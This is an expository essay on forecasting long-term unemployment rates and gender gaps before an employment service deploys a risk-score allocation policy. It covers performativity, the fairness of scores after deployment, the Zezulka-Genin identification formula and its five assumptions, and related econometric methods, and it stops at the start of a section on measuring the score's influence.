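# Forecasting the Outcomes of a Risk-Score Policy Before It Is Deployed

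## The question to answer before a risk score is used

Public agencies often can't offer a service to everyone who might benefit from it, and some now use statistical predictions to choose who gets a place. Schools use the predicted chance of dropping out to decide which pupils join a prevention programme, and child protection offices use the predicted chance of abuse to decide where to send investigators. Public employment services, the agencies that register unemployed people and help them back into work, call their version statistical profiling. The service uses what it knows about a newly registered client to compute a risk score, a number that estimates the client's chance of a bad outcome, in this case long-term unemployment (LTU), meaning twelve months of continuous unemployment.

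Suppose a service plans to rank its newly unemployed clients by risk of LTU and give out places in a programme, such as a training course, CV workshop or placement scheme, from the top of the list until they run out. Before switching to this ranking, the managers want to know what share of clients will become long-term unemployed under it, and how that share will differ between women and men. The answer depends on the post-deployment distribution, which is how outcomes would be distributed, overall and within groups, once the score informs decisions. The managers have only pre-deployment data, which are the records of clients, decisions and outcomes that the service collected before any score influenced its decisions.

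*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) uses roughly 100,000 Swiss records from 2003, in which 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed. The gap between non-citizens (51.5%) and citizens (35.7%) was far wider. A new way of allocating programme places could narrow or widen these gaps. There is reason to expect some effect, because evaluations across OECD countries find that programmes help a little on average, with large differences between programmes and between kinds of client. Studies of Switzerland, Belgium and Germany also find that the existing assignment of clients to programmes was about as good as random, so a ranking by risk score could do better or worse.

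### Scores, decisions and potential outcomes

Five variables describe the problem. A is the group a person belongs to, here gender. X is the other recorded features, such as education and employment history. R is the risk score, which a formula computes from A and X, so people with the same records always have the same score. D is the allocation decision, which is the programme, if any, that the person gets. Y is the outcome, equal to 1 if the person becomes long-term unemployed and 0 otherwise.

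Y alone doesn't show the managers whether a course changed a client's outcome. Suppose a client attended a course and found a job after five months. The course may have made the difference, or she might have found the job anyway. To distinguish these cases, statisticians write Y^d for a potential outcome, the outcome a person would have under decision d. The records show that this client has Y^course = 0, but nobody will ever see her Y^none. Everyone has one potential outcome for each decision the service could make, and the records contain only the one for the decision it made.

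Before deployment, a person's group (A) and features (X) influence the decision (D), and all of these influence the outcome (Y). The risk score (R) also depends on group and features, but the causal diagram has no arrow from R to D because the developers have computed the score and nobody has acted on it. Deployment adds that arrow, so the score now affects the outcome it predicts by affecting the decision. Caseworkers may go on deciding much as before, with the score as one new input, so the forecaster has to assume how decisions will respond. The forecaster writes this assumption as an allocation model, P_post(D | A, X), which is the probability of each decision for each kind of person after deployment. If the imaginary service follows its ranking exactly, a client whose score is above the cutoff gets a place with probability 1, and everyone else with probability 0.

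### Why accuracy on old records does not settle it

Developers usually judge a score on a test set, a portion of the old records that they hold back while fitting the formula. They call the score accurate if it does well at separating people who became long-term unemployed from those who did not. But every outcome in the test set arose under the old decisions, which the service is about to change. The test therefore measures how well the score predicts what happens to people when caseworkers treat them as they used to.

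Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* discusses a Pittsburgh model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death at hospital intake, so that doctors could decide whom to admit and whom to treat as outpatients. The model gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk, even though asthma is also a lung disease. This was because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where they did better than pneumonia patients in general. The model had the pattern in the data right, but if doctors had then admitted only high-risk patients, they would have sent the asthmatics home without the care that had made them low-risk, and more of them would have died. No test on the old records would have revealed this danger, because the asthmatics in those records did well.

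The same thing can happen at the employment office, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two equally large groups of clients. The first group's risk of LTU is 60% without a programme and 30% with one. The second group's risk is 50% without a programme and 48% with one, so the programme hardly helps them. In the past, caseworkers gave places to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The records therefore show LTU rates of 36% and 49.6%, and a perfectly accurate score ranks the second group as higher risk. If the service now gives all the places to the second group, the number of places stays the same, but LTU rises from 36% to 60% in the first group and falls from 49.6% to 48% in the second. The overall rate rises from 42.8% to 54%.

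In both cases the prediction of low risk defeats itself, and somebody will notice. Problems with predictions of high risk can be harder to notice. Suppose a service regards its highest-risk clients as hopeless and withholds courses from them. They stay unemployed, as predicted, so the score still looks accurate after deployment. Zezulka and Genin consider this failure more insidious because the agency can take the fulfilled prediction as evidence that nothing could have been done. There is some evidence for this worry. In the Swiss records, high-risk clients had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most from them.

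These effects are called performativity, the influence of a prediction, once used, on the outcomes it predicts. Performativity can be beneficial. An employment service wants its high-risk predictions to turn out wrong, because it wants to help the people concerned before a year has passed. Hospitals want the same of high readmission scores. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on performativity, describes how a high score prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, negating the prediction. A readmission score may look less accurate after deployment because the care it prompts is preventing readmissions.

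### Fairness measures face the same difficulty

Many fairness tests compare predictions with outcomes in each group, for example among women and among men. *Equality of predictive values* requires that people with the same prediction have the same rate of the outcome in every group. *Equalized odds* requires the groups to have equal rates of false alarms and equal rates of missed cases. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that a score that meets such a test on its training data will in general stop meeting it once people use the score.

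The reason takes one line of algebra. Suppose there are only two decisions, programme (1) or none (0). Let W stand for everything, recorded or not, that bears on both the decision and the outcome. Write π_t(W) for the probability of getting the programme at time t, and μ⁰(W) and μ¹(W) for the average outcome without and with it. Then the average observed outcome is

E_t[Y | W] = (1 − π_t(W)) · μ⁰(W) + π_t(W) · μ¹(W).

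Mishler and Dalmasso hold the population and the two μ terms fixed, so the same people respond to the programme in the same way. Only π_t changes, and changing it is the purpose of introducing a score. This generally changes the left-hand side, and therefore the predictive values and error rates that the fairness measures compare.

Their example concerns loans and home ownership. Without a loan, a low-income applicant has a 30% chance of becoming a homeowner. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, raising the chance to about 81%. Lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups, and the model predicts that low-income applicants will not become homeowners. That prediction is right for about 55% of them in each group, so the predictor passes the test of equal predictive values. If lenders respond to the prediction by doubling the approval rate to 60% for low-income applicants in the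 disadvantaged group only, more of these applicants become homeowners. The prediction is then right for only about 39% of them, so the predictor fails the test because the lenders' response helped people in that group.

The propositions show that predictive values and error rates *may* change after deployment, and that a fair score becomes unfair if they change by different amounts in the two groups. This is weaker than the claim Zezulka and Genin cite the result as proving, that fairness at training "entails" unfairness after deployment. The score still satisfies the fairness measure if decisions stay as they were, if they have no effect on outcomes, or if the changes are equal in both groups. An agency can hardly count on equal changes, though, and would need a forecast to know whether to expect them.

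Demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions in each group, still holds after deployment in this setting because it does not depend on outcomes. For the same reason, it cannot show whether more women will be out of work a year from now. Mishler and Dalmasso prefer to restate the other measures in terms of potential outcomes, such as the risk a person would face without help, which do not change when decisions change. But these measures also describe the score rather than LTU, which is what the managers asked about.

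### Three ways deployment can change outcomes

Deployment can change who gets which programme. This is the intended effect, and the allocation model represents it as a difference between P_post(D | A, X) and P_pre(D | A, X), the corresponding probability in the old records. Deployment might also change how well the programmes work for a given kind of person. For example, people may learn less, or more, from a course designed for a mixed class once everyone in the class has been selected for high risk. Deployment might also change who comes to the office, for instance because people whom the service placed badly lose their jobs and return.

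The forecasting method models the change in who gets what and assumes that the other two changes do not happen. *Stable effects* is the assumption that, for people with the same features, potential outcomes are distributed the same way before and after deployment. *No feedback* is the assumption that the policy does not change the mix of people arriving for a decision. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, concede that the no-feedback assumption is strictly false, since caseworkers' decisions shape the work histories of people who later become unemployed again. They hope the error is small because far more people are employed than unemployed and the service has little influence on that larger pool, but they give no measurements to support this. Under these assumptions and some further conditions, the old records and the allocation model together determine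 the forecast.

A recession would violate both assumptions, because it would worsen everyone's prospects and bring in clients from industries that had been stable. Zezulka and Genin do not consider this a flaw in the method, which is meant to estimate the policy's effect with other things equal, not to forecast the economy. That seems right, but it means an agency cannot check its forecast simply by comparing it with next year's LTU rate.

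Routine monitoring of the data will also not always show which kind of change has occurred. Machine learning researchers distinguish *concept shift*, a change in how features relate to outcomes, from *covariate shift*, a change in the features themselves. As an example of covariate shift, Fybish and Susnjak describe a triage system that changes which patients turn up, while symptoms still indicate the same illnesses. A change in who gets a course and a change in how well the course works both appear as concept shift, so an analyst who sees only that clients with a given record now do better cannot tell which change is responsible. Gaming makes the cause even harder to identify. If clients learn that high scores bring help and describe themselves accordingly, both the mix of recorded features and the meaning of a given record change.

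### Highest risk first, or middle risk first

Two policies recur in this literature, each named after a real employment service. A Flemish-style policy puts the clients at highest risk first. An Austrian-style policy concentrates help on the middle of the range and offers little to those with very good or very bad prospects. Its advocates argue that programmes are expensive and would not do much for people at either end. Zezulka and Genin object that nobody has properly justified inferring benefit from risk. A score estimates how likely someone is to stay unemployed, not how much a course would help them, and people with high scores may simply resemble those who used to get ineffective programmes.

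VDAB, the public employment service of Flanders, runs a model that estimates every day each jobseeker's chance of working at least 28 days within the next six months, a milder outcome than LTU. According to VDAB's monthly report on jobseekers, *Werkzoekendenbericht augustus 2026* (2026), the service combines this estimate with caseworkers' judgement to sort 219,218 people by their distance from the labour market. It put 17% at a short distance, which means a chance above 50%, and 58% at a long distance, which means a chance below 35%, health or welfare problems that have to come first, or both. The report does not cover the order in which staff contact people, and the evidence on that is older. Zezulka and Genin, drawing on research from 2020, write that caseworkers and managers used the scores only to decide whom to contact first. The trade magazine Computable likewise describes the model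 as a way to judge whom to work with first. The simulated "Flemish" policies, which allocate programme places by score, therefore go further than the service is known to have gone.

The Austrian system never went into nationwide operation. The Austrian employment service, AMS, planned to introduce it at the start of 2021 to sort job seekers into three groups: those with good prospects over the next six months, those with bad prospects over the next two years, and everyone else. One input, care obligations, lowered the predicted chance of finding work and by design could apply only to women. The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020. A federal court sided with AMS that December. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the country's highest administrative court, sent the case back, and the federal court sided with AMS again on 1 September 2025, reasoning that advisers kept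 full authority to decide and could override the algorithm. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting the tool's "continued use", but the tool is not in use. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had to delete everything it had developed, at a loss of around 2.5 million euros, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project.

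The court's reasoning also matters for forecasting. If advisers do make the decisions, the written rule is only a first guess at the allocation model, and a poor one if they often overrule the score.

The policy also determines whom an error hurts. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, Desiere and Struyven (2020) found that, at the Flemish model's most accurate setting, among jobseekers who later found work, those of foreign origin were 2.6 times more likely to be misclassified as high-risk. This error moves a person up the queue if high-risk clients are served first, but under the Austrian plan it could have taken away most of their support.

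Zezulka and Genin illustrate the difference for women and men with a small invented population. In it, 60% of women and 20% of men have care obligations, which raise the risk of long-term unemployment by 30 percentage points. High educational attainment and a programme place each lower the risk by 20 points. The service first assigns places at random to 40% of clients, then fits a single risk score and uses it in one of the two ways.

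| Policy | LTU, women | LTU, others | Gap (points) | LTU, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random places | 56% | 44% | 12 | 50% |
| Highest risk first | 52% | 48% | 4 | 50% |
| Middle risk first | 58% | 41% | 17 | 49% |

The last two rows use the same score, so no measure of its accuracy or fairness on the old records could distinguish the two policies, yet one cuts the gap to a third and the other widens it. The one-point drop in overall LTU under the middle-first policy matters less. In this population a place helps everyone equally, so the overall rate depends only on the number of places filled, and the middle-first rule as specified fills slightly more, for about 43% of clients. Where programmes help some people more than others, as in the Swiss records, the overall rate also depends on who gets the places.

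## Conditions under which past data determine the forecast

To forecast LTU under a new ranking, an employment service has to combine its records with an allocation model, which describes how it expects staff to use the score. Zezulka and Genin (2024) proved that a short formula combines them correctly if five assumptions hold. Under those assumptions, the post-deployment LTU rate is *identified*, meaning that the old records and the allocation model determine a single value for it. Identification is defined for unlimited records, so the error that comes from having a limited number is a separate problem of estimation.

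### The formula

Take a group a, say women, and an outcome y, say becoming long-term unemployed (Y = 1). According to the theorem,

P_post(Y = y | A = a) = Σ P_pre(Y = y | A = a, X = x, D = d) · P_pre(X = x | A = a) · P_post(D = d | A = a, X = x).

The sum runs over every pair of features x and decision d that can occur in the group after deployment. P_pre(Y = y | A = a, X = x, D = d) is the share of people in the group with features x and decision d who had outcome y in the past. P_pre(X = x | A = a) is the share of the group that had features x. Both come from the old records. P_post(D = d | A = a, X = x) is the allocation model, which gives the probability that someone in the group with features x receives decision d after deployment. The forecaster must assume this model.

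To forecast the rate of long-term unemployment among women, one finds how often each kind of woman became long-term unemployed under each decision, weights those rates by the chance of each decision under the new policy, and averages over the mix of women who register. Zezulka and Genin used this calculation to compare the two policies in their invented population with care obligations.

An analyst can estimate the old probabilities of each decision, P_pre(D | A, X), which statisticians call the propensity score, but the new ones have to come from the proposal. For an Austrian-style policy, the simplest model assigns probability 1 to clients whose score lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit h, and 0 to everyone else. A forecaster who expects caseworkers to ignore the ranking one time in four can adjust these probabilities to match. The theorem holds for any allocation model, including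 an inaccurate one. If the service assumes full compliance and gets half, the forecast will usually be wrong even though all five assumptions hold.

The formula does not include the score R because R depends only on A and X and can affect outcomes only by changing decisions, which the allocation model already describes. Two scores of very different accuracy therefore give the same forecast if they lead to the same decisions.

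### An example with two kinds of client

Suppose a service has one programme, and the only features it records are a client's gender and whether they are low-risk or high-risk. It has equal numbers of female and male clients. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Low-risk clients | High-risk clients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 50% | 50% |
| Share of men | 70% | 30% |
| LTU without the programme | 30% | 60% |
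| LTU with the programme | 25% | 45% |
| Share with a place before deployment | 20% | 10% |
| Share with a place after deployment | 0% | 40% |

Before deployment, 29% of low-risk clients become long-term unemployed, because four-fifths of them face a rate of 30% and one-fifth a rate of 25%. The same calculation gives 58.5% for high-risk clients. Women are split evenly between the low-risk and high-risk groups, so their rate is 43.75%, compared with 37.85% for men. The gender gap is therefore 5.9 percentage points and the overall rate 40.8%.

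The service now moves every place to high-risk clients. Places used to go to 16% of all clients, and high-risk clients make up 40% of the total, so there are enough places for 40% of them. The formula gives, for women,

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 45%) = 15% + 27% = 42%,

and for men,

0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 45%) = 21% + 16.2% = 37.2%.

Overall LTU falls to 39.6% and the gap to 4.8 points. Men do slightly better even though fewer of them get a place (12% instead of 17%), because a place lowers a high-risk client's risk by 15 points and a low-risk client's by only 5. Low-risk clients do worse, as their LTU rate rises from 29% to 30%.

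With a single programme, the formula has a shorter form that gives the change directly:

change in the group's rate = Σ P_pre(x | a) · [P_post(D = 1 | a, x) − P_pre(D = 1 | a, x)] · effect(a, x),

where the effect is the LTU rate with the programme minus the rate without it. For women this is 0.5 × (−0.2) × (−5) + 0.5 × 0.3 × (−15), or 0.5 − 2.25 = −1.75 points. In this form it is easy to see what drives the result. A policy lowers a group's LTU to the extent that it moves places towards those members whom the programme helps most.

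### The five assumptions

*Consistency* means that the outcome on a person's record is the potential outcome for the decision on that record (if D = d, then Y = Y^d). Zezulka and Genin call this assumption mild, and it has to hold both before and after deployment. It fails when the recorded decision does not match what happened. Suppose the records list a computer course for everyone whom a caseworker sent to one, but a third of them never attended. The outcomes recorded for the course then mix Y^course with Y^none. The analyst can fix this by defining the decision as "sent to the course", but then has to assume that people will keep attending at the same rate.

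*Unconfoundedness* means that decisions are statistically independent of potential outcomes among people with the same recorded features (Y^d ⊥ D | A, X). This is a strong assumption, because A and X must include every common cause of the decision and the outcome. For example, a caseworker may notice in an interview that one of two clients with identical files is much keener to work, and give her the course. She would have found a job sooner than the other client even without it, but an analysis of the records would attribute the difference to the course. Zezulka and Genin find the assumption reasonable where administrative data capture most of the information caseworkers use. They cite *We Would Never Write That Down*, a study by Petersen and colleagues (2021) of how caseworkers classify unemployed people, as a case where it fails.

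*Overlap* requires that any decision the new policy might make for a kind of person was sometimes made for such people before: P_pre(d | a, x) > 0 wherever P_post(d | a, x) > 0. A service that has never sent a woman on its welding course has no data on how women do after it, so it can't forecast the outcomes of a policy that would send them there. It can't forecast the outcomes of a new programme for the same reason. The new policy can, however, stop making decisions that were made before. In the example, it gives no low-risk clients a place, so the forecast doesn't use the 25% rate for low-risk clients who had one. Overlap is therefore easier to satisfy when an agency plans to withdraw a service from some people than when it plans to extend it.

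*Stable effects* is the condition P_pre(Y^d | a, x) = P_post(Y^d | a, x). A course that teaches clients to beat other applicants to a fixed number of vacancies would violate it, because the course helps each client less as more people take it and would have no effect if everyone did. Zezulka and Genin call the assumption "stable CATE", after conditional average treatment effects, which are differences between average potential outcomes. Their equation is stronger than the name suggests, since it holds the distribution of each potential outcome fixed. If everyone's risk rose by ten points with or without a programme, the programme's effects would stay the same but the assumption would fail.

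Finally, *no feedback* means that the mix of people arriving for a decision stays the same: P_pre(a, x) = P_post(a, x). This fails if people who would not otherwise have registered come in because they hear that the office now finds courses for people with long gaps in their work history. The forecast for women requires only that the mix of features *among women* stays the same. If more women registered but their mix of features did not change, the forecast of their rate would still be right, and only the forecast of the overall rate would be wrong.

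Past decisions can also change the people who return for later ones. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models a setting in which decisions change people's later scores, so each policy partly shapes the population it is later applied to. The paper starts with policies that are efficient on the old data, meaning that any more accurate policy is less fair and any fairer policy is less accurate. On the populations they produce, some of these policies are worse than others in the same set, so strong feedback can change even the ranking of policies.

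People may also respond to the policy itself. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), people change their behaviour according to what they stand to gain or lose from each classification. At an employment office, this could break either of two assumptions. If clients game the score, their recorded features change, so the assumption of no feedback fails. If clients with low scores realise they won't be offered a course and search harder, their recorded features stay the same but Y^none changes, so the assumption of stable effects fails.

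### The proof, line by line

The proof first shows that every term in the formula is well defined, because an LTU rate cannot be computed for a group with no members. Suppose some women with features x receive decision d after deployment. No feedback implies that women with features x also registered before deployment, and overlap implies that some of them received d. The old records, if large enough, therefore contain women with features x and decision d, and P_pre(Y = y | a, x, d) is well defined.

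Next, split the group's future rate by features and decisions:

P_post(Y = y | a) = Σ P_post(Y = y | a, x, d) · P_post(x | a) · P_post(d | a, x).

This is the law of total probability. It needs no assumptions and is no use yet, because all three factors belong to the future. The forecaster supposes P_post(d | a, x). No feedback allows P_pre(x | a) to replace P_post(x | a). That leaves the outcome rate, which takes five steps:

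- P_post(Y = y | a, x, d) = P_post(Y^d = y | a, x, d), by consistency after deployment.
- P_post(Y^d = y | a, x, d) = P_post(Y^d = y | a, x), by unconfoundedness after deployment.
- P_post(Y^d = y | a, x) = P_pre(Y^d = y | a, x), by stable effects.
- P_pre(Y^d = y | a, x) = P_pre(Y^d = y | a, x, d), by unconfoundedness before deployment.
- P_pre(Y^d = y | a, x, d) = P_pre(Y = y | a, x, d), by consistency before deployment.

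Substituting the last expression into the sum gives the theorem.

The five steps go from the people who will get the course to everyone with the same features, then to everyone with those features in the old records, and finally to those in the records who got the course. They must go through the wider group because stable effects is an assumption about everyone with given features, whereas the records show outcomes under the course only for the people who took it.

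The assumptions are sufficient for the formula but not necessary. The formula only requires the first and last expressions in the five steps to be equal, meaning that people with given features who get the course later do as well as those who got it earlier. That could happen even with confounding, if caseworkers picked the keenest clients in the same way before and after. But a policy that raises the share of high-risk clients with a place from 10% to 40% has to include less keen clients. Confounding is therefore unlikely to cancel out when the policy changes who gets a place.

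### Private knowledge after deployment

The proof assumes unconfoundedness twice, once for the old records and once for the period after deployment. After deployment, the assumption holds by design if a fully automatic rule assigns the places. The rule uses only A and X, perhaps with a lottery for the last few places, so two clients with the same features have the same chance of a place whatever their potential outcomes are. Automation doesn't guarantee unconfoundedness in the old records, where human caseworkers made the decisions.

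Most agencies plan to give the score to staff rather than automate the decision, and staff can override it using information that isn't in the records. To see how much this can matter, consider again the high-risk clients in the example, whose LTU rate is 60% without the programme and 45% with it. Suppose half of them have a former employer who might take them back, which caseworkers learn in conversation and never write down. The rate for these clients is 40% without the programme and 35% with it, and for the other half it is 80% and 55%, so the averages are still 60% and 45%. Suppose also that caseworkers ignored this information in the past, so the old records are free of confounding.

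After deployment the service has places for 40% of high-risk clients, as planned, and staff choose who gets them. If they give every place to clients without an employer to return to, LTU among high-risk clients falls to 50% and the overall rate to 38%. If they prefer clients who seem likely to succeed, LTU among high-risk clients is 58% and the overall rate is 41.2%. The formula predicts an overall rate of 39.6% in both cases. In the second case the policy has raised LTU above the old 40.8%, although the forecast was for a fall. The allocation model was correct in both cases and the old data were clean, so the error comes entirely from assuming that unconfoundedness still holds after deployment.

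Zezulka and Genin class unconfoundedness and overlap as questions of internal validity, meaning whether an analysis gets the effects right for the people in the records. They class stable effects and no feedback as questions of external validity, meaning whether the results carry over to the new situation. Unconfoundedness does not fit entirely in the first group, however. Rich records can support the claim that past decisions were unconfounded, but past data cannot show what staff will do with their private knowledge once they see a score.

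Clients can cause the same problem. Even if a rule offers places automatically, people may decline them for reasons related to how much they would benefit. The safest course is to treat the offer as the decision. The rule controls offers completely, so unconfoundedness after deployment holds for them. The forecaster then needs records of past offers, including those that people refused.

### Outcomes with more than two values

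Nothing in the proof depends on Y being 0 or 1. Replace "equals y" by "is at most y" in every line and the result is

P_post(Y ≤ y | a) = Σ P_pre(Y ≤ y | a, x, d) · P_pre(x | a) · P_post(d | a, x).

Computing this for every value of y gives the whole distribution of an outcome such as earnings or months out of work, from which we can calculate the median or the share below any threshold. The stable effects condition must then hold for the whole distribution of each potential outcome. For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum over x. *Nonparametric estimation of distributional policy effects* (Rothe, 2010) develops a closely related method for economists, which estimates how changing the distribution of some explanatory variables would alter the entire distribution of an outcome, including measures of inequality such as the Gini coefficient.

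The extra detail can change how a policy is judged. Let Y be the number of completed months of unemployment, so that Y ≤ 11 means a client avoided LTU. In the example, 40% of high-risk clients avoid LTU without the programme and 55% with it. Suppose that those on the programme have less time to look for work at first, so that only 15% of them leave unemployment within six months, against 20% of those without a place. Raising the share of high-risk clients with a place from 10% to 40% then lowers their LTU rate from 58.5% to 54%, but it also lowers the share who leave within six months from 19.5% to 18%. A service that reports only LTU would miss the fall in early exits, and one judged on early exits might reject the policy.

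### Who gains and who loses

Even the full distribution does not show how many individuals the policy helps or harms. Among high-risk clients, the programme lowers LTU from 60% to 45%. It might prevent long-term unemployment for 15 in every 100 clients and harm nobody. Or it might prevent it for 55 and cause it for 40, perhaps because they were in class when a suitable job came up. Both possibilities produce the same rates, as does any case in between where the programme helps 15 more people per 100 than it harms.

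Whether the programme helps or harms someone depends on *both* their potential outcomes, and every record contains only one. A randomised trial of the programme would not show how many people it helps or harms either, because it would only confirm the rates of 60% and 45%. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, makes this point about all methods of evaluation, including social experiments. He adds that the missing number matters because political support for a policy may depend on the share of people who think they gain from it.

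We can fill the gap by assuming that the programme never keeps anyone out of work, in which case 15 high-risk clients are helped and none are harmed. This assumption is about individuals, so data on group rates can contradict it only when a group does worse with the programme than without it. The managers don't need the assumption to answer their original questions about overall LTU and the gender gap, but they would need it to assess a particular client's complaint that the new policy left him without a job.

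### Other things equal

The forecast of 39.6% assumes that other conditions stay the same. If a recession in the year of deployment adds ten points to all four LTU rates in the example, the new policy will produce a rate of 49.6%, and managers who compare this with last year's 40.8% will conclude that it failed badly. But the old allocation would have produced 50.8% in the same recession, so the new policy still lowers the rate by 1.2 points. The ten points cancel because every client gets exactly one decision and the recession adds the same amount to the rate for each decision. The difference between two policies is therefore safer to forecast than the level under either one. The forecast of the difference remains valid if the background risk changes, as long as the effects of programmes stay the same.

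The cancellation fails if the recession leaves so few vacancies that a place lowers a high-risk client's risk by only 5 points instead of 15. Moving places from low-risk to high-risk clients would then produce no saving. A change in the mix of clients would also alter the result, because the average would need new weights.

The natural way to test such a forecast is to compare offices that adopt the new policy with offices that keep the old allocation over the same period. Zezulka and Genin recommend building some randomisation into policies, which would make such comparisons possible.

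### Where the formula comes from

This arithmetic, called standardisation, is much older than risk scores. Demographers use it to compare deaths in a young town and an old one, applying each town's death rates by age to the same age structure. In the example, 30% of clients with a place became long-term unemployed before deployment, compared with 42.9% of those without. The difference of 12.9 points overstates the programme's effect, because three-quarters of the places went to low-risk clients. Standardising both rates to the risk mix of all clients gives 33% and 42%, an average effect of 9 points.

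In 1986 the epidemiologist James Robins introduced the *g-formula*, which gave standardisation a causal interpretation and extended it to sequences of treatments in which each decision depends on how the patient has done so far. For a single decision made with given probabilities, the g-formula within a group is the same sum as in Zezulka and Genin's theorem. Zezulka and Genin apply the sum to a future population, which they justify by assuming stable effects and no feedback, and use it in disputes about fair scores. This is a small mathematical step, useful mostly because an agency has to write down its assumptions to take it.

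In *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economists Heckman and Vytlacil count predicting the effects of "policies never tried" among the three central tasks of their subject. The traditional approach was to build a complete model of how people make choices and then change the policy inside the model. As Heckman recounts, Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1953 that many policy questions can be answered by knowing only a combination of the model's parts that the policy leaves unchanged. The theorem fits this advice well, since it uses only LTU rates that are assumed to stay the same when allocation changes, without explaining why a course helps or how clients look for work.

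*Nonparametric Policy Analysis* (Stock, 1989) presents an earlier method with a closely similar form. One example estimates how cleaning up a hazardous-waste site would affect house prices. The analyst uses existing sales to estimate how price depends on a house's characteristics, including its distance to the nearest contaminated site. The clean-up changes that distance for some houses. The analyst then uses the estimated relationship to find each house's expected price at its new distance, and averages the differences in expected price. Distance corresponds to the decision, and the clean-up plan to the allocation model.

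Stock needs two conditions, which correspond to stable effects and overlap. The relation between characteristics and prices must not change with the policy, and the new distances must lie within the range that the data cover. The first condition can fail because people may respond to a policy in ways that change the relationships an analyst estimated before it, a concern economists call the *Lucas critique*. Stock assumes that this does not happen. As a rough guide, he considers the assumption reasonable if the clean-up is small compared with the city's whole housing market and unlikely to hold if it is large. The same guide would suit an employment service. Reassigning a few hundred places is unlikely to change what a course is worth to each person, but a fivefold expansion might.

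Heckman and Vytlacil relax the assumption that causes the most trouble, unconfoundedness. They allow people with identical records to differ in how reluctant they are to take part, and allow this reluctance to be related to how much they would gain. Let u be a person's place in the order of reluctance, from 0 to 1, and let MTE(x, u), the *marginal treatment effect*, be the average effect for people with features x at that place. The difference between policies a and b for people with features x is then

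E(Y_a | x) − E(Y_b | x) = ∫ MTE(x, u) · [F_b(u | x) − F_a(u | x)] du,

where F_a and F_b are the distributions of the probability of taking part under the two policies. The bracket is the extra share of people at reluctance u who take part under policy a. If the effect does not vary with reluctance, the integral becomes the effect times the change in participation, which is the short form of the theorem in the example above.

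For this generality, the analyst needs a variable that affects who takes part but has no other connection with the outcome. Distance to a training centre might be such a variable. A change in it must also push everyone in the same direction, so that it doesn't draw some people in while causing others to drop out. The method fails if this second condition doesn't hold. The analyst must still assume that the policy leaves potential outcomes unchanged for people with given features and reluctance to take part. Heckman and Vytlacil, like Zezulka and Genin, also set aside effects that work through the wider market.

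The theorem produces a forecast for a new policy entirely from potential outcomes, so Heckman's claim, in his comparison of approaches, that the potential-outcomes framework does not help with such forecasts is too strong. But the theorem requires added assumptions about the future, which is roughly what Heckman and Vytlacil expected. They observed that analysts who use treatment effects to make forecasts need much the same assumptions as the builders of complete models.

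Complete models can still go further than the theorem by using a theory of choice in place of overlap. Heckman describes research on college attendance that predicts how students would respond to a rise in the financial return to a degree, even if that return has never varied. In the theory, students weigh the return against the cost, so their response to past changes in tuition shows how they would respond to an equal change in the return.

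Heckman and Vytlacil also use choice theory to predict participation under a new policy. In their framework, participation is all that remains to forecast once the effects are known. Their model of participation is the counterpart of the allocation model. It could in principle cover a caseworker who decides for a client, much as Heckman's account covers doctors who decide for patients, but researchers would first have to find out what caseworkers consider when they see a score.

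## What past data cannot tell, and which measurements fill the gap

The employment service in the last section had to suppose how its caseworkers would respond to a score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, worked out what an agency could measure instead. They study software that gives a professional a prediction to use in a decision, such as a risk alarm for patients in intensive care. They define the *deployment effect* as the average outcome with the score in use minus the average outcome without it:

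τ = E_post[Y] − E_pre[Y].

For the employment service, the effect of deploying the policy is the change in the overall long-term unemployment (LTU) rate. The old records give the rate before deployment. Boeken and colleagues prove that features and outcomes from before deployment do not identify the rate after it, however many records there are.

### Two models that fit the same records

Take the earlier example of low-risk and high-risk clients, and suppose the service kept records of features and outcomes but not of who had a place. In the past, 20% of low-risk and 10% of high-risk clients had one. Under the new policy, 40% of high-risk clients will get one and low-risk clients will get none. Here are two invented models of what the programme does:

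| | Helpful programme | Harmful programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clients, LTU without / with a place | 30% / 25% | 29% / 29% |
| High-risk clients, LTU without / with a place | 60% / 45% | 58% / 63% |
| Low-risk clients, LTU before deployment | 29% | 29% |
| High-risk clients, LTU before deployment | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| All clients, LTU before deployment | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| All clients, LTU after deployment | 39.6% | 41.4% |

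The models match on everything in the records but give different predictions about whether the new policy lowers LTU. Records of who had a place would show whether the programme helps, provided that past decisions were unconfounded. But they could not show how caseworkers will respond to the score, because it had not yet influenced anyone. Even if the programme is known to help, LTU could fall to 39.6% or stay at 40.8%, depending on whether caseworkers follow the ranking or ignore it.

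The proof by Boeken and colleagues uses an even simpler pair of models. Before deployment, the outcome equals the feature in both. After deployment, it equals the feature plus the prediction plus a constant, which is 1 in one model and 2 in the other. Since the constant does not affect the outcome before deployment, no calculation on the old data can recover it. The same argument applies to an agency that already uses a score and wants to know how people would do without it, or wants to compare it with a new version.

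Zezulka and Genin's theorem is consistent with this result. They can forecast from old records because they add the allocation model, and Boeken and colleagues show that an agency has to add something like it.

### Measuring what carries the score's influence

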